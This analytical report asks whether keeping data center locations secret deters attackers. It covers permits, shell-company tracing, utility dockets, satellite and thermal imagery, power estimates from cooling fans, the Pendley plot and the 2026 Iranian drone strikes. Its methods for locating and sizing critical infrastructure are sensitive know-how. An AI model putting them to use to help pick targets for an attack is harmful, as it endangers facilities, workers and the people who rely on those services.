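Companies disputed Business Insider's count. Meta said it had 28 data centers in the United States, while Business Insider had counted 38 because some of the permits were for offices with a few servers. Equinix, a colocation company, had 79 data centers built or under construction, but Business Insider found permits for only 56 of them, missing almost three in ten. Permits can therefore be a poor guide to a company's complete network even when they cover most of it.

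An individual would have needed months to file those requests and read the replies. Business Insider put the results in an online tracker searchable by address or parent company, so anyone with a grudge against a company no longer has to do that work.

Smaller teams have done much the same for data centers that haven't been built yet. Cleanview, an energy data company, identified more than 500 planned data centers from sources that included company presentations to investors and local news stories. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, this took three people most of a summer. If each worked 60 days, each site took less than half a day of one person's time. A specific site that an operator was trying hard to hide would presumably take longer, since a team compiling a list can skip the difficult ones. But even the weakest attackers in RAND's classification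 have days to work on a target.

### Power plants, grid queues and utility cases

A hyperscaler can need so much electricity that the local utility has to build power plants for it, and in many states the utility must first justify them in filings to a public commission. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy applied to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW. Its title for the case referred only to "service to a single customer for a project in North Louisiana". According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, the application itself identified the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta.

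The docket disclosed less about how much power Meta wanted. An expert witness gave the figure in *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, but the number of megawatts is redacted in the public version. Anyone could still infer the scale of the load from the size of the plants that Entergy wanted to build for it.

In April 2026 Entergy applied for seven more gas plants, which would bring the total to ten plants and 7,540 MW. *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026), written for a group that opposes the plan, puts the computers' eventual peak demand at about 5,000 MW. This time the filings withheld the load factor (average use as a share of peak use) and most of the fuel costs. An administrative law judge had ordered Meta to produce evidence about its demand for power, its investment and the jobs it would create. *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center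 information* (Alliance for Affordable Energy, 2026) reports that the commission voted 3–1 on August 12 to overrule the judge.

A load factor seems of little use to an attacker. Other customers have a much better reason to want it, since Arbaje argues they could end up paying for the plants if Meta uses less power than expected.

Grid operators, which run the transmission network across a state or region, differ in what they publish. In 2024 MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, reported announcements of large new loads, and Epoch AI uses them to find data centers. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, knows how much power each project has requested, where it is and who is building it. It keeps these details private and publishes only totals, the Tribune reported. The totals are a poor guide to what will be built. *The shadow grid is real* reports 230 GW of requests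 in ERCOT's queue and 7.5 GW of data center load already connected.

Federal rules may eventually require more disclosure. In May 2026 the law firm Nixon Peabody told clients in *Data center siting strategies* (2026) that a mandatory national survey of data center energy use was pending. It advised them to check their nondisclosure agreements and utility contracts for conflicts with the survey.

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counted 74 gas plants, including three expansions, planned to connect directly to data centers. A developer that builds its own gas plant may not need a large-load filing, but it leaves a different record because its turbines need an air permit.

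### Identifying a code-named customer

A shell company hides its owner only until someone finds a document that links the two. Officials in Piqua, Ohio, had signed an NDA with J5 LLC, the developer of "Project Klondike", and would not reveal who owned it. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that J5 had also registered in Nevada, where its annual filing gave an address at Meta's headquarters. The manager named in that filing had the same name as a senior lawyer listed in one of Facebook's securities filings.

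The reporters then looked at who had signed J5's registrations. One signatory worked for a firm that sets up companies for clients, and a public database listed her as an officer of 78 of them. Six had links to data centers. Four of those were confirmed Meta companies, including Laidley and Wurldwide, and J5 was one of the other two.

Another company, DB Stu LLC, was planning a data center elsewhere in Ohio. Hunterbrook connected it to Meta because the same person had incorporated DB Stu and a known Meta subsidiary on the same day. DB Stu's NDA was also almost identical to the one from Piqua. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook. The case for DB Stu is more circumstantial than the one for J5, for which the Nevada address is strong evidence.

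This research required no special access, but it did take patience and some idea of where to look. Hunterbrook can have a financial reason to make that effort because it has an affiliated investment fund, although the fund held no positions related to this story. A lone attacker might well give up on the same search, but can now read the article instead. The connections in the article also make Meta's other projects easier to recognize, because the same names and habits recur.

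A single records request to the right office can sometimes reveal which company is behind a data center. Despite the NDAs that covered Amazon's Tucson campus, Arizona Luminaria obtained a one-page county document from 2023 with the line "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services (AWS)". In Indianapolis, a resident's request produced city documents that named Google as the company behind a proposed data center, according to WFYI's *Previously unnamed company behind proposed Indy data center named in new documents* (2025).

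### A public site with an unnamed customer

In West Virginia, a developer kept its customer secret even though the site was public. In March 2025, Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for Ridgeline, a gas power plant in Tucker County. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* includes the plant's location and an aerial view. Press reports describe a data center there, but the department noted that the application did not include one and did not specify who would use the power. The department added that this was no reason to refuse a permit.

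The public version also left out details of the turbines. After hundreds of comments, many asking for the missing information, the department's lawyers questioned whether Fundamental Data could withhold it. The company argued in its reply, *Confidential Business Information* (2025), that the "identity, number and configuration of power sources" were trade secrets that competitors could exploit. The letter mentions foreign adversaries only as a reason for the country to build quickly, and does not claim that the details would help someone attack the plant.

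The department accepted the redactions because it could limit the turbines' combined pollution without publishing details of each one. Schulz reported in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County* that the state's Air Quality Board later rejected most of a challenge by citizen groups.

The combined limits still reveal the plant's approximate size. The turbines may burn up to 5,650 million British thermal units of gas an hour, which is about 1,656 MW of heat. A plant that turned half of that into electricity would produce roughly 830 MW. An outsider can therefore learn where Ridgeline is and roughly how big it is, but the air permit doesn't identify the customer. That omission would hinder only an attacker looking for a particular AI company.

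### Redactions and gaps

Companies vary in what they ask regulators to withhold. Business Insider found full or partial redactions in the permits for 17 of Google's 53 data centers and 4 of Meta's 38, all on trade-secret grounds. In *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, Ehrlich (2026) used Oregon permits to list every generator at 14 Amazon data centers along the Columbia River. She couldn't do the same for Google's data centers in The Dalles because the state had agreed to treat the company's generator list as a trade secret.

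Neither company's approach makes its buildings harder to find, and the contrast between them is odd. Google was protecting the capacity of a site whose location everybody knows, while Amazon let the state publish technical details of buildings whose locations it calls confidential.

Redacting blueprints makes more sense for security. Epoch AI notes that air permit applications often include blueprints, along with the address, the owner and the planned number of buildings. Layouts are the kind of detail that RAND found scarce in 2004. A state could remove the drawings and leave the generator list, and residents would lose little.

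Permits contain little information about some sites. By the end of 2025, Meta had permits for four data centers with their own power plants. It disclosed no plans for backup generators at two of them, so Business Insider left those two out of its estimates. Business Insider's figures for Meta's Louisiana campus and xAI's in Memphis are also far too low. Permit records also omit generators that a company runs without applying for a permit. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reported that a partly built AI data center in New Jersey was running more than 60 generators without permits, which its journalists discovered with a thermal camera on a drone.

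Records can also go out of date. Soon after, or possibly just before, Louisiana approved the first three gas plants for Laidley, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a venture that took 80% of the data center and left Meta with 20%, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for investigation of the new financial arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*. Anyone who relied on the docket would have misidentified the majority owner.

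Even governments have trouble getting some figures from data centers. Texas law requires data centers to answer the state's water survey, but fewer than a fifth of the 341 that the state contacted did so in 2025, the Tribune reported. Data on water use would help a town plan for a drought, and an attacker wouldn't need it.

Public records on data centers are often scarcer outside the United States. Epoch AI says that disclosure rules vary across American states and even more between countries, and that without permits it can't forecast a site's development as far ahead. Some countries publish a good deal. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* draws on Irish planning registers, environmental licenses and policy records on grid connections. Germany's federal government, by contrast, doesn't disclose where companies plan to build, and its proposed limits on freedom of information would make the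 search harder still. In such places secrecy makes searching documents much harder than it does in Virginia, so people who want to find a data center have more reason to look for the building itself.

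## What satellite images, thermal sensors and reporters reveal

Satellites can photograph a data center even if it is missing from public records. Planet Labs, an American company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Such images can show where a large AI data center is and roughly how much power it can use. They rarely show whose computers are inside, so a reporter usually has to find that out.

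### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data centers and warehouses can look alike from above because both tend to be huge, pale and flat-roofed. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory might have one of these but rarely has all three. The table combines descriptions from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of what such images can and can't show.

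| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof | Designs differ between companies and countries, and some keep the equipment indoors |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, along the building | Bigger machines with round exhaust stacks are probably gas turbines for everyday power |
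| Substation | A gray slab with boxes, steel frames and cables | It may serve a neighbor, and in China or the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building |

The study, written by a trained imagery analyst, also includes a quick test. If an analyst sees only trucks and loading bays around the edges of a big building, it is probably a warehouse.

Most of this equipment shows up only in sharp images. The author recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or less for counting fans. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which are far too coarse to show fans but sharp enough to show a newly cleared field. New Sentinel-2 images arrive often, so Epoch AI uses them to date the start of construction.

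Leaving the operator's name off the gate doesn't hide any of these features. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building.

### From a news report to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi

Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, its researchers looked over the county on Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers. The design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

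Amazon withholds data center addresses from its own customers, yet its standard design helped strangers recognize the site. Reusing a design, like reusing a shell company's name, makes the other buildings easier to spot once someone has identified one.

The researchers had a county to start from, though. The Federation of American Scientists piece describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Most of Epoch AI's discoveries begin with company announcements, news stories, other people's databases or social media posts. Some are accidental, as when its researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When a visual search fails, they use AI tools to look for documents, which often supply a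 more precise address.

One person can search a single county fairly quickly, but the United States has more than 3,000 counties. An operator therefore gains much more by keeping the county out of the news than by keeping the street address secret.

Satellite images cost little or nothing if they don't have to be recent. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a sharp new image of one site can cost several thousand. A single order could use up the whole budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. But older images are free to browse on Google Earth, and a finished building looks much the same from one year to the next.

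### Estimating power by counting fans

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the power of the computers from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst enters the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. The formula divides by an overhead factor because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for a different figure.

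Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hyperscaler's building has 40 cooling units of 3 MW each, or 120 MW in all. With an overhead factor of 1.1, the computers would use about 109 MW and the whole building about 131 MW.

Epoch AI checked the first step of this method on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. A permit document listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one "tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

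The permit confirms the towers' capacity, but the computers need far less cooling than that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates about 79 MW of IT power for each of the site's three operating buildings, or 237 MW altogether. The seven towers could therefore remove more than two and a half times as much heat as the computers in one building produce. Google may have installed spares or left room for hotter chips. Either way, someone who had only the image and the formula would have greatly overestimated the building's computing capacity.

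Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of the Stargate campus in Abilene. Some were direct reports of the site's power, and others were Epoch AI's own estimates from cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest, which is close agreement for methods this different. But Abilene is one of the most heavily reported data centers in the world, and few sites have this many sources.

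To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch AI assumes that servers that don't use Nvidia chips need 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt of chip power, because memory, networking and other hardware also use electricity. If each chip is rated at one kilowatt, a 100 MW site would hold about 57,000 chips.

Images don't show which chips a data center contains, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the opening date. If Google opened a building in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes it contains a mix of Google's two latest chips at the time. This inference is much weaker without the owner's name, so an operator that conceals its identity also makes its computing capacity harder to estimate, even if its cooling fans can be counted in images.

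### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggested that about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data.

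Errors of this size matter to someone planning a power grid but would hardly affect an attacker who wants a large target, since a 71 MW data center and a 140 MW one are both large.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger mistakes. Epoch AI's model estimated 1.5 GW for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and applied the wrong version of the model. They caught the mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for the building's size, but they could have missed a mistake that produced a believable number.

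The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, but has no obvious cooling fans outside. This makes its power unusually hard to estimate from above. Amazon is the hyperscaler best known for hiding its addresses, but this difficulty is probably a side effect of the design. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Analysts can instead estimate their power from the generator permits that states like Virginia publish.

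### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at its launch in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, the estimate for deployed capacity had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody outside the industry knows the total. Epoch AI has to estimate how many chips companies have sold as well as how many are at each site.

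The central estimate is that 54% of the world's AI computing is missing from Epoch AI's data, but much of that is probably not hidden. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, looks for the largest sites first, and has concentrated on the United States. Chips in an older building can count as missing even if everyone in town knows about it. But Epoch AI warns that some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, and that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

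The rise from 15% to 46% in 13 months must come partly from sites that opened during the year, but it also comes partly from more searching. A small research group could therefore have found at least part of what was missing in 2025, but hadn't yet searched for it.

### Checking companies' claims against the images

The Federation of American Scientists' study examined two data centers whose locations were already known. It tested how well images can track a site, so it provides little evidence about how well they can help find one. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

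The first case was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The author compared free satellite images from 2024 and 2025 with announcements by the developer, Khazna. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only around August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the term.

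Satellites can photograph a project before its owner announces it, while its purpose is still secret. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but a viewer at the time could not have known what they were for.

The other case was xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation in the images looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it had the same capacity. This fits the utility's later statement that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

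Images also helped the neighbors of Colossus, who already knew its address but gained proof of how many gas turbines were there. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight in the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

Images taken before the roof goes on may also reveal something about the interior. The author suggests that an analyst could use the exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold. British security advice tells owners to keep layouts off public planning websites, but following it doesn't remove pictures of the open building from a satellite company's archive. A row count is much less detailed than a floor plan, and it doesn't include the alarms or access controls.

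According to the study, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellites would help much with tracking computing power, arguing that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The author agrees that a camera can't see chips through a roof, but thinks images are good enough to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's record supports the author on power, but Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, since Epoch AI has to infer the type from other information.

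### Heat as evidence that a site is running

An ordinary photograph can show that a data center is finished, but not whether it is running. A thermal camera can help show this, because cooling equipment and transformers warm up in use.

In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a London company, released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat at its cooling systems and substations. SatVu advertised the image as "near-real-time", but it was old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that it came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu had nothing in orbit at the time. HotSat-1 had lasted about six months, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*.

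Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. Its pixels are about 3.5 meters across, which is large for counting fans but small enough to distinguish parts of a campus. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* proposes using such images to check whether a whole site is operating and whether its heat is consistent with the capacity its operator claims. Investors are an obvious market, since they could learn that a data center has started up before its owner announces it. However, most of the claims about what thermal satellites can reveal come from SatVu, which sells the images.

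Heat also reveals little about the workload. A bitcoin mine and an AI data center both turn electricity into warm air, and a thermal image would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

Drones carry thermal cameras much closer than satellites do. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on March 9, 2026, over a data center that the cloud company Nebius was developing in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry data listed the first two of its six planned buildings as operational. The drone's camera showed that the cooling units on the first building's roof were all cold and that the second building was still a steel frame with some wall panels.

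SynMax sells this kind of survey and benefits from showing that other people's data is wrong. A cold roof on one day also doesn't rule out a temporary shutdown. The evidence that the second building wasn't running servers is much stronger, because it had no walls.

Satellites have removed much of the need to go near a data center, because the buyer of an image can be on another continent. Supporters of secrecy argue that searching exposes the searcher. That is still true of drones, since someone has to launch them from fairly close to the site, where guards or neighbors may notice.

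### What reporters add

Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center. For Omaha, it names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The user is harder to identify when one company rents computing from another, because the tenant may have had no part in designing the building and nothing on the roof shows who it is. A satellite image of Abilene shows two groups of buildings close together, but not who uses them. Reporting by O'Brien and others established that one was for OpenAI and the other for Microsoft.

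Reporters can find information that satellite images don't show. They can talk to people who worked on a deal, request emails from a county office, compare signatures on company registrations, or ask the tenant. Arizona Luminaria and Hunterbrook identified the companies behind code-named projects in this way, using documents that an aerial photograph could not have replaced.

Images and reporting are most informative together. Faisal (2026), in *Satellites Catch a 3.4-Mile Methane Cloud Over the Gas Line*, described how the investigative outlet Data Desk analyzed a gas leak in Mississippi on October 5, 2026. Satellites recorded the plume, and Data Desk traced it to a compressor station on the pipeline that supplies xAI's Colossus II data center. The station's owner said a loss of air pressure had opened a valve. Faisal also reported that the AI company Anthropic had leased computing capacity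 at Colossus II, which the plume could not have revealed.

Reporters also start many of the searches. Epoch AI would have had no particular reason to look at Madison County without a news story about Mississippi. A company that wants to hide a tenant therefore faces little risk from better cameras and much more from employees, contractors and officials who might talk, and from documents it doesn't control.

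### When a government restricts the pictures

Operators and their landlords try to keep sites hidden. A government can also try to hide them by stopping companies from selling satellite images. The United States did this during the Gulf war that began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran.

On March 6, Planet Labs began holding back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Five days later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. Planet said the government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. A competitor, Vantor, said the government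 had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order new images of parts of the Middle East or buy existing ones.

These restrictions were formally voluntary. American satellite companies need a federal license that lets the government order them to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, according to Columbia Journalism Review. It may not need to, because it is these companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) pointed out.

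Europe followed with a much smaller restriction. On July 13, the Council of the EU agreed to an American request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data by 24 hours. The delay applied to a specific area in the Sea of Oman, according to Geoawesome.

The stated purpose of withholding the images was to keep Iran from using them to choose targets. The main concern was for troops, although Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centers in March. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. News outlets reported that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing it with satellite images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the places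 American companies had stopped covering.

Journalists had a harder time. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post found that at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment had been hit at American military sites. Because of the restrictions, the Post's reporters had to start from 128 images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and they checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images. Planet had restored some access by November.

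Delaying an image's release can still protect things that move. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, thought two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. For a data center, even two weeks achieves almost nothing, because the building will be in the same place when the picture comes out. Planet's older images also remained available, and the Post's reporters used them. Vantor's limits could cover its archive, but the company can't recall copies that customers already have.

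A blackout on satellite images of data centers could hide construction that began after the blackout started and damage from an attack. Hiding the damage might help a defender a little, since an attacker could not easily tell whether a strike had worked. But a blackout would also make it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims. Epoch AI, for example, buys images from vendors including Vantor and Airbus. A request from Washington might stop Vantor's sales, but Airbus, a European company, could keep selling to anyone.

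When American regulators revised their satellite imaging rules in 2020, they acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data as American ones, and promised to limit any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". A permanent nationwide ban on pictures of data centers would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

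## Whether secrecy has stopped attackers

Outsiders can find many of the largest data centers, though the search can take anywhere from minutes to weeks. A longer search protects a building only if someone who could have attacked it gives up or runs out of money before finding it.

### A simple cost test

Suppose an attack costs A dollars for someone who already has the address, and finding the address costs S dollars. Time and the risk of getting caught count too, but dollars are easier to compare. An attacker with less than A can't carry out the attack even with the address, and one with at least A + S can pay for both the search and the attack. Secrecy therefore stops only attackers who have at least A but less than A + S. The figures in the table are invented.

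| Attacker | Means | Attack (A) | Search (S) | A + S | Does secrecy stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | $2,000 | $1,700 | $500 | $2,200 | Yes |
| Lone bomber | $8,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,500 | No |
| State | $10 million | $300,000 | $1,000 | $301,000 | No |

The thief is $200 short and gives up. If someone publishes the address, S falls to almost nothing and the thief can go ahead. A better lock that raised A to $2,200 would also have stopped the thief, and it would still work after the address was published.

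The number of attackers who could afford an attack but not the search for the address as well depends on how their budgets are spread. Suppose that each time the budget doubles, half as many would-be attackers have at least that much. Secrecy would then stop S ÷ (A + S) of those who could afford the attack if they had the address, where A is the cost of the attack and S is the cost of the search. If the search costs $500, that is 9% of bombers whose attack costs $5,000 and 83% of vandals whose attack costs $100. On these assumptions, secrecy is more effective against petty crime than against attacks that could take a data center offline.

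The test also assumes that the attacker wants a particular building. For an attacker who would accept any data center, S is close to zero.

### Seth Pendley's list of addresses

The best-documented case of a lone attacker is that of Seth Pendley, a militia supporter who pleaded guilty in 2021 to plotting to attack an Amazon data center in Virginia. The investigation began on January 8 of that year, when someone who had seen his posts on a militia forum contacted the FBI, according to *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas. By the end of the month, Pendley was exchanging encrypted messages with an FBI informant.

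In late February, Seth Aaron Pendley sent an informant his list of data center addresses. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. Agents arrested Pendley in April after he loaded fake explosives into his car. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, as CBS News reported in *Texas Man Seth Aaron Pendley Gets 10 Years*.

Neither the Justice Department's summary of the complaint nor its account of the plea says where the list came from. Dallas Observer's *Wichita Falls Militia Supporter Pleads Guilty to Plot* says only that he had researched Amazon's data centers. He had chosen at least three of them in northern Virginia and drawn Amazon's locations on a map of the state, according to Dallas Observer's *Feds*. He had the list within about seven weeks of the tip to the FBI, and possibly much earlier.

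Amazon's secrecy therefore didn't keep Pendley from choosing targets, and it may not have been much of a burden to him. He had lost his job during the pandemic and spent more and more of his time online, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Feds say man accused of wanting to blow up the internet*, so a long search would have been easier for him than for someone with a job. Addresses were easier for him to get than explosives, which he might never have obtained without help. In that case, the difficulty of the attack itself would have stopped him.

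Pendley gave himself away by telling strangers that he was planning something deadly. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that his search for the data center's location exposed him, as supporters of secrecy would hope a search would.

Pendley was also wrong about what he would hit. He thought the servers did work for the FBI and the CIA, and he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". Data Center Dynamics explained that roughly that share of traffic passes through Northern Virginia as a whole, and that destroying one data center would not have taken either agency offline. Pendley knew the addresses but not what the servers there were running, and he went ahead anyway. Someone who understood how Amazon spreads its work across many sites might have seen less point in the plot.

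### The drone strikes of March 2026

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same day. Amazon first said "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one of the Emirati sites. It attributed the damage to drones a day later, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment, and water from the firefighting did further damage.

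Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Chan described the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier software failures at Amazon, which had caused outages worldwide. But Christian (2026) wrote of regional and global disruption in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

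Amazon groups its data centers so that others can take over when one fails, but that works less well if several fail at once. This made the damage from the Iranian attacks hard to absorb. Amazon's UAE data centers were still not working normally on March 11, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

### Whether Iran meant to hit them

Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn reported that Amazon declined to comment on the claim. Just Security pointed out that it was unclear how anyone could learn a data center's role by bombing it. heise online's *Iran* noted that nobody could verify Fars's statement, and that Iran might have been justifying accidental hits after the fact.

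*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, called it highly likely that Iran had deliberately targeted the two UAE data centers, citing the fairly precise Iranian strikes in the Gulf and the large size of a data center. It attributed the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, while Amazon said a drone had struck close to the building. Just Security left open whether the drone had narrowly missed the data center or had been aimed at something else.

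If the hits were accidents, they aren't evidence about secrecy. If Iran aimed at the UAE sites, it knew their locations by the second day of the war and had probably found them before the fighting began. It can't have gotten those locations from the 2018 WikiLeaks list. The UAE strikes are therefore fairly strong evidence that Amazon's secrecy failed against a state, while the Bahrain damage adds little.

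How Iran located the buildings is not publicly known. *GEOINT in the Iran War*, a briefing by the security company Resecurity, says without offering evidence that Iran compiled lists of data centers from open maps, commercial satellite images and possibly insiders. The images and targeting data that Iran reportedly received from China and Russia may also have helped. Any of these methods would have cost very little compared with the hundreds of drones and missiles Iran launched at its neighbors on the war's first day.

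### Attacking without knowing the workload

RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centers it hit. Cloud companies don't say where they keep each customer's work, and can move it between sites. Responsible Statecraft stated as fact that the cloud that served Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. Just Security found no public information that any military in the conflict had used these data centers. It added that American rules normally require contractors to store government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises.

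So Amazon had kept the workloads secret, as it had in Pendley's case, and again this didn't prevent an attack. RUSI suggested reasons for Iran to attack even without knowing what the data centers were running. The strikes could damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, and the outages made ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Almost any large data center run by an American company would have served both purposes.

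Under the law of armed conflict, on the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a building has a military use should presume that it is civilian. Uncertainty about a data center's workload therefore protects it from attackers who obey that rule, but others can use it as an excuse to strike, because the company won't show what the computers are doing. In that case, secrecy about workloads could make civilian data centers more likely to be hit.

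### Threats and later strikes

In mid-March, Iran's Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), published a list of further targets. According to All Israel News' *Iran names Google, Amazon, Microsoft as targets in widening regional conflict*, the list included 29 sites in Israel, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain belonging to seven American companies.

Many of these were offices and research centers, including Nvidia's engineering center in Tel Aviv, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*. Companies don't usually hide their offices, because employees and customers need to find them. If a company's data centers are hard to find, an attacker can therefore target one of its offices instead, which may have more people in it than a data center.

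The threats grew more specific on March 31, when the IRGC named 18 American companies as legitimate targets, according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). Three days later it released a video showing a blurred satellite image of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, followed by sharp footage of the site. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", The Next Web (2026) reported.

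The video was effective propaganda, but it's poor evidence that Iran can find hidden sites, because the Abu Dhabi campus was never hidden. It was one of the investments announced around President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, and it was still under construction when the video appeared.

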